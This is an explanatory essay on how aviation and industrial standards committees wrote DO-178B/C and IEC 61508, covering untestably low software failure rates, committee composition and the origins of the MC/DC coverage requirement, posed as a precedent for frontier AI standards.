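# How Consensus Committees Came to Write Demanding Software Safety Requirements: DO-178C, IEC 61508 and the Question for Frontier AI

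## Why software needed its own safety requirements, and what a consensus standard is

A consensus standard is a document that a committee of interested parties approves after addressing sustained objections. Approval need not be unanimous, and the standard is not in itself law. The companies that will have to follow a standard usually sit on the committee that writes it, so people disagree about how demanding it can be. Some think such a committee can write safety rules that are expensive for its members and change how they work. Others expect it to settle for what most members already do, because the firms that would have to change are on the committee and have reason to object.

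The disagreement now matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anyone who hopes that standards committees will control the risks of these models needs an example of such a committee writing demanding rules for software. The two strongest candidates are DO-178C and IEC 61508.

DO-178C is the standard that aviation authorities normally use to judge the software in civil aircraft. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote it together and finished it in 2011. It lists objectives for planning, writing and checking the software, activities that can satisfy those objectives, and the evidence a developer must be able to show.

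IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. An example is a controller that opens a water valve when a vessel gets too hot. The standard is generic and has seven parts, and other committees adapt it for sectors such as process plants and machinery.

Whether these two settle anything depends on what counts as demanding. Here, a requirement is demanding if it is costly to meet, specific about what the developer must do or show, checkable by somebody else, and beyond the common practice of its time. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a committee can easily approve a long and expensive list of things its members were already doing, which is roughly what a sceptic would predict. Thomas (2017) came close to the sceptics' view in *Safety-Critical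 Systems*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, arguing that major improvements in engineering methods usually arrive only after a major accident, when an official inquiry compels an industry to change.

### Random and systematic failure

Both standards respond to a problem that older safety engineering could mostly ignore. Engineers in chemical plants and refineries worried about pipes that corrode and valves that stick. These are random hardware failures, which come from wear or degradation. Nobody can say when a given valve will stick, but engineers can get a usable estimate of how often valves stick by observing a large enough batch. They can then use such estimates to work out how reliable each part must be, and add a spare where one part is not reliable enough.

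A systematic failure comes from a mistake in a system's specification, design, construction or operation. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the IEC 61508 definition, under which the failure follows deterministically from its cause and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Circumstances that trigger the failure once will trigger it every time. The standard's use of "random" can mislead people who know some statistics. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems* pointed out that the word does not have its mathematical sense in IEC 61508 and means only that equipment breaks. Every other failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic.

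Software has only systematic faults. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day of use to the last. A spare computer running the same program therefore does not protect against a bug, because both machines will make the same mistake on the same input.

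Systematic failures existed before software. Safety engineers assumed that good practice would remove them and, according to Thomas, left them out when they calculated failure probabilities for electromechanical controls. Computers made this approach hard to defend. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), which describes a draft of IEC 61508, lists problems found when plants first adopted computer control in the 1980s: inadequate safety requirements, inadequate procedures for validating software, and documentation that nobody had checked against the plant itself. It also cites an analysis of 34 control-system incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which found that 60% of the failures had been "built in" before the system entered service.

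Software can have a meaningful failure rate. A bug stays the same, but the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so failures are spread over time much as random ones would be. Butler and Finelli model software failures this way. Thomas takes the same view, and thinks some engineers are wrong to conclude that a failure probability makes no sense for software because a bug either causes a failure or does not. The failure rate is, however, difficult to measure.

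### What testing can and cannot establish

Aviation rules in the United States and Europe require that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. Thomas repeats a derivation of this figure from a 1982 British textbook. It assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

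A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A single unit running day and night at exactly the permitted rate would take that long, on average, to fail once. Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter case, a probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours:

| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.14 million years |
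| 10 | about 114,000 years |
| 100 | about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | about 114 years |

They add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten, and that a single observed failure is very weak evidence anyway.

A developer can also run the software for a long time without a failure and calculate what failure rate that supports. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To have 99% confidence that the rate is no worse than λ, that chance must be 1% or less, so T must be at least about 4.6/λ. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this gives the 4.6 billion failure-free hours that Thomas quotes, or around 500,000 years. The result also requires that future inputs resemble the test inputs, that the testers notice every dangerous failure, and that nobody changes the software in the meantime. If even one line changes, the developer must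 restart the test unless they can prove the change harmless.

One way researchers tried to get around this was extrapolation. A program fails less often as its developers remove bugs, so a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the improvement and predicts the failure rate of later versions. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. The curve implied that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach an acceptable failure rate, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

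Another idea was to have separate teams write the same program and let a voter take the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, this can make failures very rare. Three versions that each fail once in a million executions, run once a second, would produce a wrong majority about once in 10⁸ hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more coincident failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Even a better result could not have shown that the method was safe enough, because coincident failures rare enough to be acceptable are also too rare to observe in any test of feasible length.

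These results apply to systems that run continuously and must almost never fail, such as flight controls, which take in ten or more inputs a second. They do not show that software reliability can never be measured. Butler and Finelli calculate that software that receives one input a day, and that can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about sixteen months of testing to reach the same target. The computer that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England is also rarely called on. Its regulators asked for no more than one failure in a thousand demands, which Thomas says was feasible to demonstrate statistically. By his rule of thumb, 4,600 demands without a failure would give 99% confidence.

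Ashmore (2014) concludes in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that, because quantification works in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, a standard is unlikely to make it an explicit objective. A developer who merely follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. The sceptics are right that committees tend to leave out requirements that some members cannot meet, even where others could.

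### Grading the rigour of development

Aviation and industry reached broadly the same conclusion, that if nobody can measure the failure rate of finished software, one can at least prescribe how people build and check it, and prescribe more where a failure would do more harm. Software assurance means the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence in what the software will do. The ILO Encyclopaedia explains that it came to rely on procedures and standards describing the methods to use because no method of quantification had won wide acceptance.

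In DO-178C, software has a level from A to E, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The number of objectives rises from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, with the fourth the strictest. The level depends on how much the plant relies on the system for safety, so it takes into account how many people are exposed, how often and for how long, as well as how severe the injury could be.

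The weak point is the link between the practices required at each level and the reliability they achieve. Thomas finds no evidence to support the way either standard assigns practices to levels. He argues that nobody can show by experiment that software has reached even the lowest of the four integrity levels for continuous operation, so nobody can show that extra practices cut the failure rate by a further factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand. Butler and Finelli had already argued that experiments can rank development methods only for software of low or moderate reliability, and that above that the choice rests on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiment.

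It matters who sat on the software committees, in large part because the members had to agree on how much work was enough without a measurement to settle the argument. When a test can show whether a product is good enough, a committee mostly has to agree on the test.

### How a committee makes a standard

RTCA began in 1935 as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, an association of American government agencies and aviation companies, and became a corporation in 1991. It writes its standards in special committees, which it sets up at the request of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, or of two or more member companies. Whoever makes the request must draft terms of reference that explain why the document is needed and define its scope. RTCA's Program Management Committee approves or rejects these terms, and the special committee then usually has two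 years for its first task. When a draft is ready, anyone may comment on it, normally for at least 30 days. The special committee decides what to do about each comment and sends the document back to the management committee for publication. RTCA says this process brings together "diverse and sometimes competing interests".

A committee can address an objection without accepting it. Minutes published by RTCA (2025) show that a report on aviation data security reached the management committee with every comment marked as resolved, despite one formal "non-concur" over the definition of cyber security.

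The FAA limited its own role in RTCA's committees. Under FAA rules of the period, the agency's staff sat on the committees without a vote and did not normally chair them. An FAA order on the use of RTCA puts its membership at more than 400 agencies, associations, companies and universities in the US and abroad, and a yearly review examined whether the membership of the senior committees fairly represented the aviation community. The committees also served as federal advisory committees, so they had to give public notice and hold open meetings. One such notice, the Federal Register's *RTCA Program Management Committee* (2011), dates from the autumn when DO-178C was nearing completion.

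EUROCAE does the same work in Europe through working groups that meet jointly with RTCA's committees, so both can publish the same text under two numbers (DO-178C is ED-12C in Europe). Each body has its own approval process. In minutes from RTCA (2026), a EUROCAE representative explains that EUROCAE's Technical Advisory Committee had not approved the terms of reference of one such working group by ballot, and that the group would present them for approval at the committee's January 2026 meeting.

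The IEC's members are national committees, which nominate experts to the groups that draft standards. Each draft goes out for comment and is revised before the national committees vote on it. In Britain, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, that industry association is one of the organisations that nominate members to the British Standards Institution subcommittee dealing with IEC 61508. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current, and the association expects the third in early 2027.

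### How a voluntary document acquires force

None of these bodies can compel anyone to follow its standards. A standard gets its force from outside, most directly from a regulator that recognises it. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that airborne software meets the law. An applicant who chooses it must follow the FAA's guidance in all applicable respects, which includes satisfying every objective for the software's level. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows an alternative only if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it for the product concerned. Recognising a standard is a separate decision from publishing it, with its own consultation.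 Before EASA first recognised DO-178C, it received 122 comments from the FAA, five national aviation authorities, professional organisations and private companies.

A contract can also make a standard binding. If a buyer writes the standard into a purchase order, the supplier must comply with it even if no law requires it.

Liability works more slowly. British law does not name a software standard, but it requires every employer to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since 1949, the courts have read this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer must prove the disproportion. A published standard makes this harder, because a court or an inspector can use it to see which precautions other engineers thought practicable.

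## The committees that wrote DO-178, DO-178A, DO-178B and DO-178C

Aviation committees have written four versions of DO-178, and most of what makes it demanding dates from DO-178B, which RTCA published in 1992. The original DO-178 collected good practice but set no specific objectives. DO-178A required more, but companies and authorities disagreed about how to meet it, and DO-178B was largely a response to those disagreements. DO-178C kept most of DO-178B.

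### From good practice to process requirements, 1980 to 1985

RTCA set up its first software committee, SC-145, in May 1980. EUROCAE already had a software working group, WG-12, and by October it had its own document ready to publish. According to the historical appendix in RTCA's DO-178B, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), EUROCAE held its document back and wrote common guidelines with RTCA instead. RTCA published DO-178 in January 1982, and EUROCAE published ED-12 soon afterwards. Without common guidelines, a manufacturer selling aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic might have had to satisfy two different documents.

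DO-178 gave certification authorities (the regulators that approve aircraft) and applicants (the companies seeking approval) a basis for discussing software. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a conference presentation by a Boeing engineer, describes it as a set of best practices whose intent applicants were supposed to meet, with no guidance on how to do so. DO-178 sorted software into three tiers (critical, essential and non-essential) and connected the checking of software to the aviation regulations. But it did not discuss how companies should organise software development or make clear which documents an authority would want to see. Elliott says people quickly agreed that it needed revision.

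RTCA's executive committee reached the same view early in 1983, a year after DO-178 was published. It set up SC-152 to use what companies and authorities had learned from certifying aircraft and engines that contained software. DO-178A came out in 1985, and EUROCAE's ED-12A had identical technical content. When the FAA recognised DO-178A, it described the contents as verification, validation, documentation, quality assurance and configuration management (tracking which versions of the code and documents make up a product).

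Elliott calls the requirements of DO-178A rigorous. They arrived as many new companies were starting to make avionics containing software, and these inexperienced companies did not understand how to satisfy them. He says entire projects failed because applicants and authorities had different ideas of what DO-178A required. Authorities in different regions also disagreed. Elliott was looking back from 2011 and gives no project names or costs, so his practitioner's account is little evidence of how common such failures were. The appendix to DO-178B supports only his claim that people disagreed about what DO-178A meant. It says DO-178A was replaced because people were interpreting some crucial parts of the text differently and because software technology had advanced in ways SC-152 did not foresee.

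### Who wrote DO-178B

The FAA formally asked for a revision of DO-178A early in 1989. RTCA first put the request to an ad hoc group with representatives from the FAA, the airline pilots' union, the associations of airlines and business aircraft operators, and ARINC, a company that supplied communications and technical services to airlines. The group included no aircraft or equipment makers. It reviewed experience with DO-178A and recommended a new committee. RTCA created SC-167 that autumn, and EUROCAE revived WG-12 to work with it.

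One of the eleven items in SC-167's terms of reference was to assess whether the existing software levels, and the amount of analysis and testing for each, were adequate. The revised criteria had to "support objective compliance demonstration", which addressed the disputes over DO-178A. The committee also had to recommend "suitably rigorous techniques" and work out which documents applicants really needed to produce. RTCA's leadership had asked for rigour and a clearer way to show compliance before the members began to negotiate.

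The historical appendix does not name the members of SC-145 or SC-152, but DO-178B includes a full membership list, with about 270 names, for the committees that wrote it. Honeywell had 18 people on the list, one of them a consultant, and Boeing had 17. The list also includes people from Aerospatiale, British Aerospace and Airbus, from the engine makers General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, and from many equipment suppliers. The FAA had 25 people, more than any company. Another 11 came from the civil aviation authorities of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada, so regulators made up about 13% of the total.

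Some committee members came from universities, NASA, software houses and consultancies. They would never have to pay for compliance, so they had no compliance costs of their own to keep down, and a few stood to gain from strict rules. Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178* (2022), a white paper promoting the testing company LDRA, credits LDRA's chief executive, Mike Hennell, with helping to get objectives on structural coverage into the standard. LDRA sells tools that measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Neither Hennell nor LDRA appears in DO-178B's membership list, so the white paper may overstate his role, or he may have influenced the standard in some other way. Either way, LDRA had a commercial incentive to favour these objectives.

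The list also includes researchers who had studied whether software reliability can be measured. George Finelli of NASA, whose calculations with Ricky Butler showed how long it would take to measure it by testing, was an officer of the verification group. Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight had tested the idea of writing several versions of the same program, was a member. The committee hoped to set numerical limits, so it examined methods for estimating the probability that errors remain after verification. It concluded that the available methods did not justify the confidence such limits would require. RTCA therefore published no software error rates, though an applicant may still propose a reliability model and try to persuade the authority to accept it. For flight-critical software, this decision looks more like a technical judgement than a veto by companies that disliked the limits.

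### The regulators' part in the drafting

FAA staff served on SC-167 as officers as well as ordinary members. Roger Seeman of Boeing chaired the committee, Michael DeWalt of the FAA was its secretary, and FAA staff were among the officers of the groups on system issues and on verification. A regulator, Daniel Hawkes of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, chaired WG-12, the committee's European partner.

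In November 1990, about a year after SC-167 began, representatives of certification authorities from several countries also met for the first time as the Certification Authorities Software Team, or CAST. They wanted to give the people drafting DO-178B a consistent view. This dealt with one of the complaints about DO-178A, that applicants got different answers in different regions. It probably also gave the authorities more influence over the drafting. A company that objected to a proposed requirement was arguing with the people who would later decide whether to accept the finished document, and they were trying to take a common position.

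The historical appendix does not attribute any requirement to a particular member or authority, so we cannot tell from it how much of DO-178B came from CAST. The dates and CAST's stated purpose show that the regulators tried to shape the text together. Their numbers and the offices they held gave them the opportunity, but this evidence does not establish that they wrote the demanding requirements.

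### Levels, objectives and evidence

DO-178B was a complete rewrite that replaced the old tiers with five levels, A to E. Before engineers set the level for a piece of software, they assess the safety of the whole system to work out the worst effect of a failure. They then look up the objectives for that level.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives in DO-178B (with independence) | Objectives in DO-178C (with independence) |
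|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: may cause a crash | 66 (25) | 71 (30) |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, possibly serious or fatal injuries | 65 (14) | 69 (18) |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 57 (2) | 62 (5) |
| D | Minor: a noticeable problem, such as a change of route | 28 (2) | 26 (2) |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who checks an item cannot be the person who produced it. Independence accounts for most of the difference between Levels A and B in DO-178B. Level A has only one extra objective, the testing requirement known as MC/DC, but 11 more objectives need an independent check. The number of objectives rises most between Levels D and C. These counts are a poor guide to cost because some objectives take far more work than others.

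The objectives are in ten tables. The first tables cover planning, development, and the checking of requirements, design and code. The rest cover testing, the checking of the verification itself, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. Each row gives an objective, the levels at which it applies, whether it needs independence, the document that should contain the evidence, and how strictly the company must control changes to that document.

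Two of the objectives are that the software architecture is consistent and that the test procedures are correct. To meet the second, a company must have its test procedures reviewed and keep the results of the review. According to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), DO-178B mistakenly listed the test procedures themselves as the evidence for this objective. DO-178C corrected the error.

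DO-178B also covers matters that DO-178A did not. If a company replaces a required check with a software tool, and nobody verifies the tool's output, the company must first show that the tool deserves at least as much confidence as the check. If a tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, as a code generator's does, the tool's development should meet the same objectives as that software. DO-178B gives guidance on reusing older software and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. An applicant can use another method to meet an objective if the authority agrees.

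Leslie Johnson, a Boeing engineer who appears in the membership list as L. Schad, identified the demands for evidence and rigorous verification as the difficult part. A company needs a trail of documents showing that it followed its processes and corrected them when necessary. It also needs evidence that somebody checked every document, review, analysis and test for accuracy and completeness. Companies usually provide this evidence with checklists, which they archive with the certification records.

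The tables in DO-178B gave everyone the same objectives, which was an improvement on DO-178A, but people still had to decide whether a given piece of evidence met them, and they continued to disagree. In an extract published by the University of Glasgow, Johnson says the weakness in practice was a lack of consistent training for the FAA's engineers, the private engineers to whom it delegates work, and foreign agencies, which made their findings vary. CAST found that many projects were not complying and that authorities assessed projects in widely different ways, so it developed a standard series of reviews.

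SC-167 also compared its work with a November 1991 draft on software for industrial safety systems, a forerunner of the software part of IEC 61508. RTCA reports that DO-178B generally satisfied the intent of this draft. The two standards therefore come from engineers who knew something of each other's work, so they are slightly weaker evidence than two independent cases of a committee arriving at demanding requirements.

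### Whether industry wanted the detail

Manufacturers may have accepted DO-178B because vague rules had cost them more. Under DO-178A, a company could finish most of a project and then learn that the authority expected something different. Producing evidence after the fact is expensive, and sometimes impossible if nobody kept the records. Meeting a long list of known objectives can be cheaper than meeting a short one that an official may interpret unexpectedly. The instruction to make compliance objectively demonstrable fits this explanation well.

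I would be a cleaner story if the manufacturers had asked for the revision.

The formal request came from the FAA, and the group that endorsed it represented airlines, pilots and operators. Nobody appears to have compared the cost of failed projects under DO-178A with the cost of meeting DO-178B. Some people in industry later found DO-178B's detail too confining. According to Elliott, the complaints that led to DO-178C included that DO-178B was not goal-oriented enough and that it made applicants directly address even objectives that might not apply.

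The desire for predictability also explains only part of the result. It gives companies a reason to want specific, checkable requirements, but a short, easy list could have met that need. The most likely reason the requirements were strict is that the FAA and the other authorities would not have recognised an easy list. Grading the requirements by level must have helped too, because a company had to do the most expensive work only where a failure could do the most harm.

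It is harder to tell whether DO-178B went beyond the common practice of its time. Ferrell and Ferrell, one of whom sat on SC-167 for Boeing, describe it as "industry consensus opinion on the best way to ensure safe software". This suggests the experienced firms regarded much of it as good practice they already knew. But it probably went well beyond what the newcomers who had struggled with DO-178A were doing.

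### DO-178C, "without raising the bar"

After 1992, another joint committee answered questions about DO-178B and published clarifications, but it could not add requirements. Meanwhile, developers were adopting methods that DO-178B barely covered. Aviation Today (2005) reported that the FAA had doubts about whether object-oriented software would behave deterministically. It also reported that the FAA had to assess software developed with model-based design case by case. In model-based design, engineers build a model of what the software should do, which they can use to run simulations or generate code.

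The authorities had also been filling gaps themselves. CAST began issuing position papers in 1998, and the FAA and European authorities had their own guidance. According to Pothon, one aim of the revision was to bring this material into a document approved by consensus. If companies had refused to agree on a new text, they would still have faced the rules that the authorities had written without them.

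RTCA and EUROCAE approved a new joint committee, SC-205/WG-71, in December 2004, and it first met in London in 2005. Its members included regulators, manufacturers and consultants, as before. Pothon explains that DO-178B was thought to balance effort and confidence well, so the committee worked to update it "without raising the bar". The committee's directives required it to consider the economic impact of changes without compromising safety, and to tie changes to a documented need and a defined benefit. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* adds that members discussed requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular product is safe, but decided to keep changes to a minimum.

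Companies with projects under way also influenced the outcome. The committee first intended to merge DO-178 with the equivalent document for ground systems such as air traffic control. RTCA and EUROCAE rejected the merger, partly because some industry representatives worried about its effect on those projects.

DO-178C nevertheless has five more objectives than DO-178B at Level A. Some of the increase came from "hidden objectives", which DO-178B had included in its text but left out of its tables. One of these is to verify any code the compiler adds that can't be traced to the source code. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its own engineers, rates most revisions as moderate, meaning that the basic concepts are the same but the engineers will need to look for different documents or analysis.

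The committee put the new methods into three supplements, on model-based development (DO-331), object-oriented technology (DO-332) and formal methods (DO-333). Each supplement adds, changes or removes objectives for companies that use its method. This let the committee keep the main text independent of any technology, and a later committee can add a supplement without reopening the main text. A separate document, DO-330, covers tool qualification and is also meant for use outside aviation.

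The object-oriented supplement caused the most trouble. In object-oriented programming, a programmer can write a general component and derive specialised versions from it. In Elliott's example of what can go wrong, a general speed controller has a function that increases speed, and other code relies on the speed being above zero after calling it. Somebody then derives an automatic controller that manages speed in another way and leaves the old function empty. The other code calls the empty function, the speed stays at zero, and the program fails when it divides a distance by the speed.

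The subgroup was supposed to correct and expand an existing handbook on the subject. Its members disagreed so badly that they made little progress in two years, and the subgroup became, in Elliott's words, the "problem child". New people then joined, abandoned the handbook and rebuilt the supplement around a principle that the computer scientist Barbara Liskov put forward in 1987: anything provable about all objects of a general type must also be true of its specialised versions. The full committee passed the supplement in Paris in October 2009, but some members were still attacking it in November 2010, at what was meant to be the last meeting. The model-based supplement was still unfinished at that point. RTCA approved DO-178C and its supplements in December 2011.

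Elliott remarked that the meaning of "consensus" changes as the work goes on. DO-178B opens with a dictionary definition of consensus as general agreement. Squair (2018), in *Collected stopgap measures*, reports that the front of DO-178C has a drawing titled "consensus", which shows the delegates voting in a lecture theatre with about half of the hands raised. Squair, a safety engineer who has used the committee's documents, finds them uneven and calls the object-oriented supplement unhelpful. Daniels (2011), in *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee*, compares the process with the one behind a British military software standard, and asks whether a large team that considers every point of view produces a better standard than a small one that can keep it coherent.

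The committee also had to write down the reason for each objective in DO-178B, more than a decade after its publication. Pothon says the plan was to do this early, because it would have helped resolve some of the arguments over the main text. The explanations came too late for that, so members debated what to change without an agreed account of why each requirement was there.

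## Structural coverage objectives and the MC/DC test requirement

MC/DC, the extra objective at Level A, stands for modified condition/decision coverage. It belongs to a group of objectives on structural coverage, which become stricter as the level rises:

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement in the program at least once | A, B, C |
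| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome independently | A |

A condition is a single true-or-false item, such as whether the landing gear is up. A decision is one condition, or several joined by words such as "and" and "or". Level D has no structural coverage objective.

### What a gap in coverage can reveal

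Engineers measure coverage on tests they have already written from the requirements. They first check that every requirement has tests, including tests with abnormal inputs. Then they run the tests and record which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, they have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test, or the programmer may have added sensible code that nobody wrote a requirement for. The code may also serve no purpose, in which case it should be removed.

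Engineers must close the gap with tests that come from requirements, even if they have to write a missing requirement first, rather than by reading the code and writing a test that happens to run it. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that people who write tests from the code tend to treat whatever it does as correct. They also cannot discover a requirement that the programmer left out. DO-178A had asked for "structural testing" without defining what kind or how much each level needed, which helps explain why applicants and authorities disagreed about it.

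Good tests of the requirements can still miss part of a program. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)* (Chilenski, 2001) gives the example of a program that receives three lengths and reports whether they form a triangle and, if so, which type. The requirements suggest checking first that the triangle is possible and then working out its type. But a programmer might work out the type first and then check validity separately for each type. Testing one impossible triangle would then test the requirement but only one of the three validity checks.

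RTCA later published an explanation, quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, of why DO-178B's drafters added structural coverage. The drafters realised that requirements-based tests could not give enough evidence that software had no unintended functions. Code with no requirement behind it might never run during testing and then do something dangerous in flight. Coverage analysis was a technically feasible way to look for such code. It cannot rule out unintended behaviour, because code that works in one test may misbehave with other inputs.

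### A worked example

Statement coverage is easy to satisfy with a poor test. Suppose a program should divide z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0. A single test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the division, but it would also do so if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", so the test would not expose the mistake.

A landing-gear warning illustrates the stricter criteria. It should sound when an aircraft is low (A) and its landing gear is up (B), or when the pilot presses a test button (C), so the decision is (A and B) or C. Exhaustive testing would try all eight combinations of the three conditions. Decision coverage needs only two tests, such as TTF (A and B true, C false), where the warning should sound, and FTF (only B true), where it should not. A program that checked only whether the aircraft was low would pass both.

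MC/DC needs four tests: TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT. For each condition, two of these tests differ only in that condition and have different outcomes.

| Condition | Pair of tests | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A (aircraft low) | TTF and FTF | true, then false |
| B (gear up) | TTF and TFF | true, then false |
| C (button pressed) | TFT and TFF | true, then false |

Three pairs would take six tests if none overlapped, but TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs. In general, the first condition needs two tests, and each further condition can reuse an earlier test and add one more. A decision with n different conditions therefore needs at least n+1 tests, while exhaustive testing needs 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. Hayhurst and colleagues calculate that exhaustive testing of a decision with 36 inputs would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. At that speed,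 the minimum of 37 tests would take less than half a second.

Tests that satisfy MC/DC can still miss errors. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes A and (B or C). The test button now works only when the aircraft is low. All four tests still give the right answer, because the only one that presses the button, TFT, does so at low altitude. The four tests also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code, so a coverage tool would report nothing missing. If the engineers had used FTT instead of TFT, they would have pressed the button at high altitude and found the mistake with the same number of tests. This is one reason it matters that tests come from the requirements. A requirement that the button must always work gives engineers a reason to try it at high altitude, even when they could reach 100% coverage without doing so.

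Most decisions in real avionics are much simpler than this one. Chilenski collected 20,256 logical expressions from the Level A software of five avionics units on two aircraft models. About 81% had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. About 96% had three conditions or fewer. Only 296 had more than five, though two of these had at least 36. MC/DC therefore adds testing for a small part of the code.

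### Arguments about what the definition means

DO-178B defines MC/DC precisely, but testers cannot always satisfy the definition as written. In the decision (A and B) or (A and C), DO-178B treats each appearance of A as a separate condition. A tester must change one condition while holding all the others fixed, which is impossible for either A because both are the same variable.

Masking MC/DC, a looser form than the original unique-cause MC/DC, gets around this by letting other conditions change if they cannot affect the outcome. In (A or B) and (C or D), for example, a tester showing the effect of A may change C and D as long as at least one of them is true in each test. Masking can need fewer tests, in theory as few as 2√n rounded up for n conditions, or 7 instead of 11 for ten conditions. Chilenski found a modest saving for small expressions, with an average of 5.5 tests instead of 6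 for those with five conditions. He recommended masking mainly because it accepts more combinations of tests, so engineers' existing tests are more likely to meet it already.

For some years people disagreed about whether masking MC/DC was allowed. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) described one commercial tool as not fully compliant with Level A because it measured the masking form. Four months after the paper was presented, members of CAST, the group of certification authorities, agreed at a meeting that masking should be acceptable. The FAA lists MC/DC among the definitions that DO-178C changed.

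People also disagreed about what "decision" meant. Dupuy and Leveson applied the word to expressions that control which branch a program takes, such as those in an "if" statement. Hayhurst and colleagues applied it to every logical expression, including one whose result the program stores for later. The second reading can require more testing. The certification authorities eventually set out their position in *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)*, which acknowledges the confusion.

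The number of tests MC/DC requires also depends on how a programmer lays out the code. The line E = (B or C) and D has three conditions and needs four tests. A programmer can split it into two lines, A = B or C followed by E = A and D, which give the same result. The three tests TFT, FTF and FFT (the values of B, C and D) are then enough. But D is false in the only test where C is true, so the tests never show that C can make E true.

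These weaknesses matter because the requirement is supposed to be checkable. But the disagreements they caused were narrower than those over DO-178A, because everyone could agree on what a complete set of tests looked like for most decisions.

### Where MC/DC came from

There is little record of what committee members said about MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues repeat what they call a "legend" that some people wanted exhaustive testing of every decision in Level A software, which would have been impossible for the largest decisions. If the story is true, MC/DC was a compromise between those people and members who wanted something weaker, and the committee chose a requirement well above the weakest option.

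Chilenski and Miller's *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994) is the best-known early paper on the criterion, which they describe as a response to the need for extensive testing of complex logical expressions in safety-critical applications. The paper came out almost two years after DO-178B, so the committee cannot have taken the idea from it. Their employers are a better clue to the idea's origin, since Chilenski and Miller worked for Boeing and for the Collins avionics business of Rockwell, and a Boeing engineer had chaired the committee.

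MC/DC therefore probably originated in industry. It remains unclear whether Boeing or Collins already applied it to its own software before 1992. If one of them did, the committee made a leading company's practice a condition of approval for everyone else's most critical software, which would have been demanding for the others but little extra work for that company. If neither did, the members accepted a new burden for themselves, which is much harder to reconcile with the view that committees only write down what their members already do.

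The committee could base both the structural coverage objectives and the MC/DC requirement largely on existing work. DO-178A already required some kind of structural testing. Engineers who tested electronic circuits already had the two ideas that MC/DC depends on: a tester must be able to set an element's inputs and see its effect at the output.

For much of the industry, however, MC/DC seems to have been new and unwelcome. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a survey of aviation software companies in which many developers considered the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to the lack of literature on MC/DC. In 1999, Michael DeWalt, who had been secretary of the committee that wrote DO-178B, gave an FAA seminar talk titled "MCDC, A blistering love/hate relationship". Companies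 that pay for testing have a reason to exaggerate its cost, so the survey is weak evidence of what MC/DC actually cost them. But so many developers probably wouldn't have struggled with something that was already common practice. On this evidence, MC/DC is a better example than most of DO-178B of a consensus committee asking for more than the industry normally did.

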